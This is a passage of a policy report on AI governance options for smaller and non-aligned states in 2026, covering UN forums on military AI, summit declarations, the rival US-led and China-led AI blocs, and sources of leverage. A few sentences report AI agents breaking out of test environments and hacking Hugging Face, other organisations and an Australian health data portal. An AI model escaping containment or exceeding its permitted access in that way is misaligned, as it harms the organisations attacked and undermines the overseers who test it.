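In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) calls the meeting on military AI held from 15 to 17 June 2026 the first of its kind under UN auspices. Most states wanted a lasting UN process, according to Just Security, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which every UN member can join. China supported a new process, while the United States did not attend the meeting.

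Russia attended and said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the major powers. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every UN member and decides by consensus. Earlier that year, the United States had prevented the commission from meeting formally because it opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies. Either country could therefore block proposals from smaller states in the forum Russia was offering.

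In October 2026 the First Committee arranged further talks in Geneva for 2027 and 2028, according to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). This gave smaller states the continued discussion most of them had asked for, but governments have not yet agreed on what it should produce. SIPRI also warns that companies invited for their expertise may gain undue influence over the rules. Even when states make the final decision, they can depend on a company's account of what the technology can do. That risk is probably greatest for the governments Bhila described, whose only disarmament diplomat has no specialist at home to consult.

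#### AI in nuclear command

Mexico set the agenda on nuclear weapons with a 2025 resolution demanding that people keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi and six nuclear-armed states (Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States). The full General Assembly then adopted it by 118 votes to nine, again with 44 abstentions.

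The opposition was about more than human control itself. The United States, Britain and France had jointly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. India, which was not among the eight, told the First Committee in October 2026 that humans should make such decisions, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Nuclear-armed states seem more willing to state the principle themselves than to have the Assembly demand it of them. Mexico won a clear majority for its wording, but the resolution is a recommendation and provides no way to check any state's command system.

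### A scientific panel and a dialogue open to everyone

Smaller states have their most secure place in talks on civilian AI in two bodies that the UN General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence on risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all UN members together once a year. Neither deals with military AI, and the Panel may not tell governments which policies to adopt.

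The Panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The Secretary-General proposes them, aiming to balance regions and gender, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may have the same nationality, so American and Chinese members can together hold at most four seats, although companies from those two countries build nearly all the leading models. The members include Balaraman Ravindran of India, Vukosi Marivate of South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Uganda. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

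The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. That September the Panel published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government without its own AI institute can use such a report instead of relying on a company or a great power for facts. But the Panel cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or its records.

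Governments themselves have a seat in the Global Dialogue, though it cannot impose rules. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia abstained in November on a resolution about the two bodies because developing countries had no secured funds to participate meaningfully in the 2027 meeting.

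Russia had written that resolution, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. A committee of the General Assembly approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to the Russian news site Nakanune. The European Union objected that the text would influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments in that process had discussed the substance. Mexico voted for it but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly had set up both bodies without a vote fifteen months earlier, but Russia's resolution divided the countries that most need them.

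### What India changed in New Delhi

A separate series of summits on civilian AI began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, where 28 countries discussed catastrophic risks from frontier models. Seoul and Paris followed. In February 2026 India became the first country of the Global South to host one, and it emphasized access to AI and its use in development.

Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It promotes voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of AI applications that other countries can copy. A year earlier, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

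India got both powers to sign the declaration, which shows that a large non-aligned state can lead such a meeting, but it did so with a text that required little of either. During the summit the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said his country totally rejected global governance of AI, and nothing in the declaration gave the United States a reason not to sign. The summit's priorities were better than Bletchley's for governments that mainly want affordable AI for farmers and clinics. They were less useful to governments worried about losing access to a model or about an accident in a foreign laboratory.

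### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

That second worry grew over the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists the European Union and 20 countries as signatories.

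| Alignment | Countries that signed |
|---|---|
| Treaty allies of the United States | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Turkey |
| Member of the Russian-led alliance | Kazakhstan |
| Neutral European states | Ireland, Moldova |
| Members of the Non-Aligned Movement | Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, United Arab Emirates |

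More than half of the countries that signed are American allies. At most seven are non-aligned, and four of those (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) let American forces use bases on their territory. India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and Nigeria did not sign, nor did Britain or France.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) sets out the signatories' three demands. They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Finally, they ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when an AI system crosses a defined capability threshold.

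The incident reports could matter most to countries that host no AI developer, since no published rule requires Washington and Beijing to warn anyone else about what they share through their channel. The signatories also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute, could use that access immediately, but a poorer country would first need staff.

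The Call does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting, what governments could do once they met, or how inspectors would get into an American or Chinese laboratory. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call, but he has no power to create the institution.

### The answers in the Security Council

Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable AI. France, which presided over the Council that month, called the meeting and argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

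The United States refused international control of AI. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the Council, Kratsios urged governments to build their own expertise and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

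China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and invited countries to join China's governance initiative, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China had not signed the Finnish and Norwegian text. It showed smaller states more sympathy than the United States did, but neither country committed to their proposals. Russia, too, wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control.

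Seven of the Council's 15 members in 2026 belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, and three of the 15 (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia) had signed the Call. These states could speak, but any permanent member could have vetoed a resolution. France also invited outside speakers. Xinhua's Chinese-language report names four: Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

The company heads asked for more than their own government would accept. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the Assembly that a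 handful of technology companies were bypassing the UN and its Panel.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. This attention has not yet given smaller states any power over frontier AI. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's health data portal, for example, no international body could investigate.

### Paris, Manchester and a deadline from Guterres

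Three more proposals followed in November. On the 9th, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two of the six countries, France and Canada, belong to NATO, so at most four non-aligned governments took part.

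In September, Secretary-General Guterres asked the General Assembly for a global framework to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he added a one-year deadline, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Developing the framework at the UN would give every non-aligned state a seat in the talks. But Guterres can only propose it, and the country with the strongest models has rejected global governance.

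*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced that Britain, under Prime Minister Andy Burnham, would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so an agreement there would be useful but hard to reach. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and South Africa are also members, so the largest non-aligned economies could help write the compact, but most smaller ones could not. The African Union has held a seat since 2023, but its 55 members share it. Even a member's participation can depend on the host. President Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in the United States.

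### Do declarations lead to binding rules?

Supporters of these texts expect them to build norms that governments follow even without a legal duty. One precedent is the General Assembly's 1963 declaration of principles on outer space, most of which states turned into a treaty four years later. Officials can also cite a declaration when they write national laws or instructions for their armies.

Finnemore and Sikkink put the turning point for a norm at a third of all states, which would be about 65 today. Nearly that many endorsed each of the first two REAIM texts. Barely half that number endorsed the 2026 text, although that summit asked more of governments and was always likely to lose some of them.

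Critics answer that governments can use a declaration to avoid a treaty. At the Rio summit of 1992, states could not agree on a forest convention, so they adopted principles labelled in their title as not legally binding. There is still no forest treaty. Malaysia and India were among the states that opposed a convention, so great powers are not alone in preferring non-binding commitments.

The timing on military AI gives the critics some support. In February 2023 the United States launched a voluntary declaration on military AI and autonomy, about a week before Latin American and Caribbean states demanded a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at Belén. The declaration let the United States say it was acting responsibly without accepting a ban. But many governments, including the Dutch, have backed both REAIM and negotiations on autonomous weapons, so a country can support one and still want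 the other. The United States has also since suspended work on its own declaration, so its opposition to binding rules doesn't depend on having a softer text to offer.

States have a set of elements for an agreement on autonomous weapons, and a vague declaration could displace them. That risk is less serious for targeting software and frontier models. No draft treaty on targeting software has comparable support, so a non-binding principle on testing or record-keeping would at least be a start. Its value would depend on how specific it was. For example, a duty to keep records of each strike would be more useful to Iran than a general promise of human responsibility.

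### More meetings than a small delegation can attend

A government that wants to follow all these talks in 2027 will have to send people to the expert group on autonomous weapons and the new dialogue on military AI in Geneva, the REAIM summit in Nairobi, the Global Dialogue in New York and the next civilian AI summit, which Switzerland will host. Just Security warns of "process fatigue", since states already have UN working groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons to attend.

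The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that such fragmentation helps powerful states. Many narrow agreements and occasional summits make it harder for weaker countries to form lasting coalitions or trade support on one subject for support on another. A powerful state can also move to a new forum when the majority starts to gain influence in the old one.

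Their theory describes the effect on a country like Zambia well but explains the cause less well in this case. The United States has mostly been leaving AI forums, and allied middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea, France, Norway and Britain have created most of the new ones because they wanted faster progress than the existing bodies allowed. The result can still favour large delegations, whether or not anyone intended it.

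Smaller states also have more chances to influence the talks when there are several forums. Mexico got its vote on nuclear command in the Assembly, where no nuclear power could veto it, and India and Kenya could each volunteer to host a summit. A single body that worked by consensus would require less travel and fewer staff, but Russia or the United States could then block everything. Just Security nevertheless suggests that the organisers of a new UN process might have to offer those two countries a consensus rule to get them to join. For a country with one diplomat, a single working group that decided by majority would probably be the best arrangement, but the United States would almost certainly not join.

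## Can a country work with both AI blocs without joining either?

Most countries can still work with both blocs. A government can download a Chinese model, or buy American chips if Washington allows the sale, without joining either. But since December 2025 the United States and China have each founded a group of partner countries, and Washington has begun telling its partners that they cannot work seriously with both.

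### What each group asks and offers

Pax Silica is an American-led group that tries to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea founded it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026. Most signatories are American allies, but at least seven belong to the Non-Aligned Movement: Chile, India, Panama, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

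The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". Its signatories say they intend to invest together and to protect sensitive technology from "undue access or control by countries of concern", according to the Indian news agency ANI. They do not name China, but they clearly mean it. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complains that the criteria for joining are unclear and the commitments vague.

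In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate American text, the AI Opportunity Statement. It favours "pro-innovation" regulation, private investment and wider access to computing power, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*.

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is more formal. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body. Of the 29, 22 belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, going by the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. Iran, Sudan and Vietnam were among those that signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with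 Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding document | Non-binding declaration | Agreement creating an international organisation |
| Size | 25 signatories (August 2026) | 38 signatories (November 2026) |
| Purpose | Secure supply chains for AI | Cooperation on civilian AI and wider access to it |
| What members undertake | Joint investment and protection of sensitive technology | Joint work on governance, standards and safety |
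| What members hope to gain | Investment, technology and a place in the supply chain | A voice in standards, training and shared technology |

Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee a country access to chips or models. Britain, Japan and India had joined by June 2026, but the American export order still cut them off from Fable 5, like everyone else.

WAICO has had little time to give its members anything. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China became the first signatory to approve the agreement only in November. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software among the organisation's main functions. The value of a voice in those standards depends on who adopts them. Companies that sell worldwide mostly follow standards from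 older bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, in which WAICO's members can already take part. If the members required their suppliers to meet a WAICO standard, China would probably have the most influence over it, because its market is by far the largest among them.

According to Global Times, China has also promised 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. China made these offers to developing countries in general, so a government may not have to join WAICO to benefit.

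### Washington's demand to choose

In August 2026, Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signers of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the draft, membership in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft did not mention China, but a US official told Reuters its purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether the wording would change.

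By October the department was making a similar demand in public. It said countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica "while substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing ...", the administration's term for AI (Associated Press, *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn*, 2026).

The objection changed from membership in WAICO in the draft letter to substantive engagement in the public statement. Under the public wording, a country might avoid the objection if it joined WAICO but did little there, and might face it without joining if it ran its public services on Chinese models. Washington would decide what counts as substantive, so it could make exceptions for countries whose minerals it needs.

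China has made no comparable public demand. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that Washington already has a powerful network of allies, while Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition. If that is why China has made no such demand, it could make one once it has the partners it wants.

### Kazakhstan, a member of both

Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups when Reuters described the letter, and it still belonged to both in late October. It belongs to a Russian-led military alliance and is only an observer of the Non-Aligned Movement, so it is not strictly non-aligned. But it has tried to balance Russia, China and the West since independence, and its experience is the best test so far of whether dual membership can last.

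Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, joined Pax Silica in Washington in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. The ministry had kept a draft of the Chinese agreement open for public comment until the day before the signing. Elgeldina reported in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* that the ministry expected no negative social, economic or legal consequences from joining. Washington's draft letter became public the following month.

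Kazakhstan can offer critical minerals, cheap electricity and a trade route between China and Europe that bypasses Russia. American officials cited the minerals and the route when they welcomed the country, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. In return, Kazakhstan wants to stop being mainly a supplier of raw materials. Madiyev hopes the country will process minerals at home, build data centres and train engineers, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Казахстан присоединяется к инициативе Pax Silica для развития AI-инфраструктуры*.

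Kazakhstan's largest American deal is an investment of up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, in a "data center valley". Local officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The two figures are hard to compare because the first is a ceiling for future spending and the second is money already invested, probably in many industries besides AI. Neither is evidence that joining a group brings investment. The Chinese companies invested before WAICO existed, and a non-binding declaration does not entitle Kazakhstan to Nvidia's chips.

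Those chips could also force Kazakhstan to choose between the blocs. Washington began requiring chip licences for Kazakhstan, among other countries, in 2023. Kazakhstan is in a customs union with Russia, so American officials have reason to worry about where the chips end up. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies gives them another reason to refuse a licence. Washington could therefore make licences for Kazakhstan's data centres conditional on the country's conduct without expelling it from Pax Silica.

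Kazakhstan would lose few services by leaving WAICO, because the organisation has barely started work. But leaving would offend China, a neighbour and one of its two largest trading partners, whose leadership in creating the organisation President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev has publicly praised. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that the country is in a "very precarious spot". Kazakhstan could more quietly keep both memberships and let its WAICO membership become a formality, which the State Department's wording seems to allow.

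### American chips and Chinese models in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates had to give up Chinese hardware before it got much from the United States. In 2023 and 2024, the country's leading AI company, G42, began removing Huawei equipment, and G42's investment fund sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security terms worked out with the US and Emirati governments. The United States also attached conditions when it allowed G42 to buy advanced chips in 2025.

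The Emirates joined Pax Silica and stayed out of the first round of WAICO signatures. By July 2026 Washington had relaxed its chip controls for the country after its support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If the support was the reason, the Emirates got better access partly by taking a side in a war, which a non-aligned government would find much harder to accept than a ban on Huawei.

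Saudi Arabia mixes suppliers more openly. It was not among the Pax Silica members that Kazakh and American officials named in June 2026, nor among the 29 countries that signed in Shanghai. Its state-backed company Humain has a deal for Nvidia chips, and in September Humain presented a platform built on a Chinese company's open model. It has so far kept the Nvidia deal.

The two cases suggest that a country can hedge, keeping ties with both rivals so as not to depend on either, more easily in software than in hardware. Washington can withhold or attach conditions to each shipment of chips, but it can't recall a model that Humain has already downloaded. The phrase "substantively engaging" is still broad enough to cover using such a model.

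### India inside one group

India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, after the group's founding. It was not among the first 29 WAICO signatories. Indian media presented Pax Silica as mainly about semiconductors, but the State Department had always treated it as being about AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Some commentators saw it as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints, which is a good reason to join. A year before India joined, the Biden administration had planned to cap the country's chip purchases.

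Washington's terms for India went beyond AI. That same month the two governments announced a framework for a trade deal, in which they promised to increase trade in data-centre processors. The United States also dropped a 25 percent tariff it had imposed over India's purchases of Russian oil, and said India had committed to stop buying that oil.

India has kept its independence mostly through what it does outside the two groups. It remains in BRICS with China and Russia, and in November it voted for Russia's resolution on the UN's AI bodies. Membership in Pax Silica evidently does not determine how a country votes. But India has a market of 1.4 billion people and very many software engineers, so Washington has more reason to be patient with it than with Panama.

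Indonesia and Malaysia face the same choice from the other side, having joined WAICO but not, as far as is known, Pax Silica. Mari Pangestu, an economic adviser to the Indonesian government, said the country should be able to be part of both and "choose the best system". Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, is considering joining WAICO. Its decision will be a better test of the American demand than Kazakhstan's was, because Kazakhstan signed before anyone outside Washington had seen the demand.

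### Do "swing states" gain power from ambiguity?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a theory of why such countries may have more influence than their size suggests. "Technological swing states" have real technical capacity and no exclusive commitment to either rival, but they cannot impose rules on others. They benefit from uncertainty about which technologies and rules will prevail. Waiting avoids the risk of being locked into the losing side, and both rivals must keep competing for their support in the meantime.

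Tran's more original argument is that a country whose institutions both great powers trust can act as a broker by providing audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Governments rely on these because nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, and each power has trouble checking the other's claims.

The evidence consists of three case studies:

- South Korea delays and hedges. It sells more than half its exported chips to China and depends on the United States for its defence. When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China.
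- Singapore aligns selectively, working with different partners on different subjects. Industry groups have used its 2019 framework for AI governance as a template.
- India tries to change what the talks are about. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved attention from risk towards development and inclusion.

These three cases are thin support for a claim about power. South Korea is an American treaty ally, so only Singapore and India are evidence about non-aligned states. All three countries are technologically strong, and Tran chose them to illustrate the theory without comparing them to a country that tried ambiguity and failed. Tran acknowledges that the selection is limited and does not claim a full causal theory. The Singaporean case shows that companies adopted a framework, but not that Washington would accept a Singaporean audit of a Chinese model.

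The South Korean case has also become weaker. Tran warned that the waivers depended on American discretion, and at the end of 2025 the United States replaced the open-ended ones with one-year approvals. The delay gave the companies about three years to adjust, but the United States kept control of the waivers.

### Aligning or preserving a choice

Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued in February 2026 that aligning with one superpower is the most coherent strategy for many middle powers. An aligned country gets better access sooner and avoids having to combine rival systems. But it loses access to technology and markets that the other side controls, and has few alternatives if its patron changes course. Chatham House therefore advises governments to put the terms in writing, including guarantees of access and when the patron may suspend it.

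Chatham House thinks hedging between AI suppliers works best for countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have deep expertise and face no immediate threat to their existence. A government that hedges has to be able to combine, say, American cloud services with Chinese hardware and its own models, and to replace a supplier quickly. It may also arouse suspicion on all sides. Japan is an American ally, so a country can hedge without being non-aligned.

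Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) puts more weight than Chatham House does on keeping a choice open. It accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but argues that together they can preserve meaningful control over their technology. Chatham House also lists pooling resources as an option, so the two differ in emphasis. Much depends on whether these countries can act together.

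Events since February weaken the case for simply aligning with one bloc. When the June export order came, no ally had a published guarantee of the kind Chatham House recommends, and Pax Silica does not provide one. But a country without money, energy or minerals may be unable to obtain such a guarantee. It may also be unable to hedge, because a ministry without specialists will struggle to run three suppliers' systems side by side.

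### When rivalry stops improving the terms

Countries between the two Cold War blocs played them against each other. In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, partly to keep the Soviet Union out. They withdrew the offer in July 1956, after Nasser had bought Soviet-bloc arms and recognised Communist China. Nasser then nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. Egypt built the dam with Soviet money, but it got better terms from the rivalry only after a war.

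The claim is plausible for AI but hard to prove. According to the research lab AidData, Chinese state bodies have given grants or loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, with Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana among the main recipients. Some of these countries have neither rare minerals nor rich governments. But China was lending heavily in Africa long before the AI race, so some of this money would probably have come anyway.

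The advantage may not last. Suppose a country values an American package of chips and investment at 60 and a Chinese package at 40. Before the country commits, Washington has to offer something worth more than 40. Once the country has built its data centres around American chips, switching might cost it 30. The Chinese package would then be worth only 10, and Washington could cut its own to just above that without losing the country.

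Both packages together might be worth 85 to the country, which is less than the sum of their separate values because they partly overlap. If a bloc demanded exclusivity, the country would lose 25 even if it chose the better package. It could ask for compensation, but its bargaining position is strongest before it chooses, so it needs to get long-term guarantees then.

Rivalry also stops helping other countries when one of the alternatives disappears. In August, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to Reuters. Trump said in November that his administration would not let companies build data centres overseas. If both governments kept their best technology at home, a country could stay on good terms with both and still be unable to play one off against the other.

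## What leverage do smaller states have, and could a coalition use it?

Smaller states supply much of what AI companies need, including chip-making machines, minerals, electricity and customers. American allies provide most of what is hardest to replace. Non-aligned states tend to have things that buyers can get elsewhere or that affect AI only indirectly. A state has strong leverage if others would lose a lot without its supplies and could not soon replace them, and if it could withhold them without doing itself much harm.

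| Source of leverage | Main non-aligned holders | Main holders allied with the United States | How fast others could replace it | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making | Malaysia, Singapore | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | Many years for the hardest steps, less for packaging | Lost exports and American retaliation |
| Minerals and gases | Congo, Indonesia, Chile, Qatar | Australia, Canada | Months to years | Lost export income |
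| Energy and data-centre sites | Gulf states, Malaysia | Norway, Canada, Australia | Quickly before construction, in a few years afterwards | Lost investment |
| Markets and regulation | India, Brazil, Indonesia | Most of the European Union, Japan, Britain | Slowly, if the market is large | Tariffs and loss of services |
| Votes and legitimacy | About 120 NAM members | Fewer votes, but larger diplomatic staffs | No substitute, but great powers can ignore the result | Usually low |

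### What each kind of leverage is worth

Allied middle powers have the most leverage in chip-making. According to Brookings, the American technology industry depends on lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, wafers and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. But the Netherlands could not simply threaten an embargo, because ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, where Washington could stop the supply. Brookings advises these countries not to use such supplies to apply pressure, since that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid.

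A supplier that restricts exports can lose its leverage if the buyer learns to make the product itself. After Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own industry to replace them, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers, much faster than it replaced Japanese photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. How long a supplier's leverage lasts therefore depends on the product.

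Non-aligned countries mostly handle the last steps of chip production. Malaysia does about 13 percent of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging, and Liu notes that Vietnam wants to raise its share from one to eight percent in ten years. But most packaging of leading AI chips takes place in Taiwan, and companies could move simpler packaging to another country more easily than they could replace ASML.

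Non-aligned states hold a larger share of the market in minerals, but this gives them less influence over AI. Congo mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, and the price more than doubled. But Congo lost months of export income, and battery makers had another reason to use designs without cobalt. Chinese companies also refine most of the ore, so the shortage hit them before it could affect the United States. Indonesia gained more when it banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, because Chinese companies then built smelters there, but the ban gave it no say over anyone's technology.

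Helium matters more directly to chips because factories use it to cool wafers, and Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's supply. Draper's *G7 France* lists helium and semiconductors among the products affected by the 2026 war with Iran. Qatar could therefore disrupt chipmaking by withholding helium, but it hosts the largest American base in the region and would risk its own protection.

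A country with cheap electricity has the most leverage before a developer builds a data centre there, because it can set conditions while the developer still wants the site. Afterwards the host can tax the data centre or close it, but the owner can move much of its computing to another country over the internet. The US government can also refuse to license chip exports to the host.

Large markets are harder to replace, and India, Brazil and Indonesia all have one. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries including India, Brazil, South Africa, Japan, South Korea and the European Union's members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety rules. Companies would have to test models before release and submit to independent audits. The plan's advantage is that non-aligned members would contribute several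 hundred million internet users, whom AI companies want.

Recent attempts to regulate or tax American technology companies have gone badly, though. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. India had abolished its tax on online advertising that spring, while negotiating with Washington. Companies can also withhold a product from a market whose rules they dislike, and the regulator then has to explain the loss to its citizens.

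Voting is the easiest form of leverage for smaller states to use. In December 2017 the United States threatened to cut aid to countries that opposed its recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital, but 128 countries still voted against the recognition in the General Assembly. The United States moved its embassy to Jerusalem five months later anyway.

### How leverage changes with the technology

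Governments have to decide which of these assets to develop before they know how AI will turn out. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment sort the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones.

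| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In a Chokepoint World, developers learn to prevent distillation, the training of a rival's weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and the American lead grows. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict access. Winter-Levy and colleagues think that for some middle powers the best protection may be a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea already have such a place, but Congo and Indonesia do not and would have to accept whatever access Washington allowed. Even the three chip suppliers might not have long to bargain, because a superpower with far better AI could learn to replace them sooner.

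Under Tiered Access, Washington can still decide who gets the best models, but slow progress gives other countries years to negotiate, find substitutes and build data centres. Customers in India and sites in the Gulf would probably be worth more to American companies than in a Chokepoint World, because the companies would need income over a long period.

If progress is fast but cheap models stay close behind, a threat to withhold the best model would lose most of its force. Chips and electricity would still be scarce, so chip-making allies and energy exporters such as Saudi Arabia would keep their leverage. *Transform or Die* warns that a country with neither could copy a good model and still fall behind because it could not run it widely or reorganise its economy in time.

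In the Adopt for Advantage scenario, buyers need little leverage because they can switch suppliers and have time to learn. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advises middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, and that advice fits this scenario best. Hosting a frontier developer would matter less than having hospitals and tax offices that use AI well.

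At the end of 2026, AI progress is fast and open models trail the best models by months. That puts the world close to Transform or Die for office work, but closer to a Chokepoint World for cyber defence.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* considers whether AI's value is mainly military or economic. Customers would have more leverage if it were mainly economic, because a great power can keep a military system to itself but gets the economic benefit of a lead only by letting companies, and ideally allies, use the technology.

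Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend finding a chokepoint because it helps in almost every scenario and helps most in the dangerous ones. Most non-aligned states would have to create one from nothing. Taiwan did so with semiconductors, but it began investing in them in the early 1980s and took decades to become indispensable.

### A treaty to stop the superpowers

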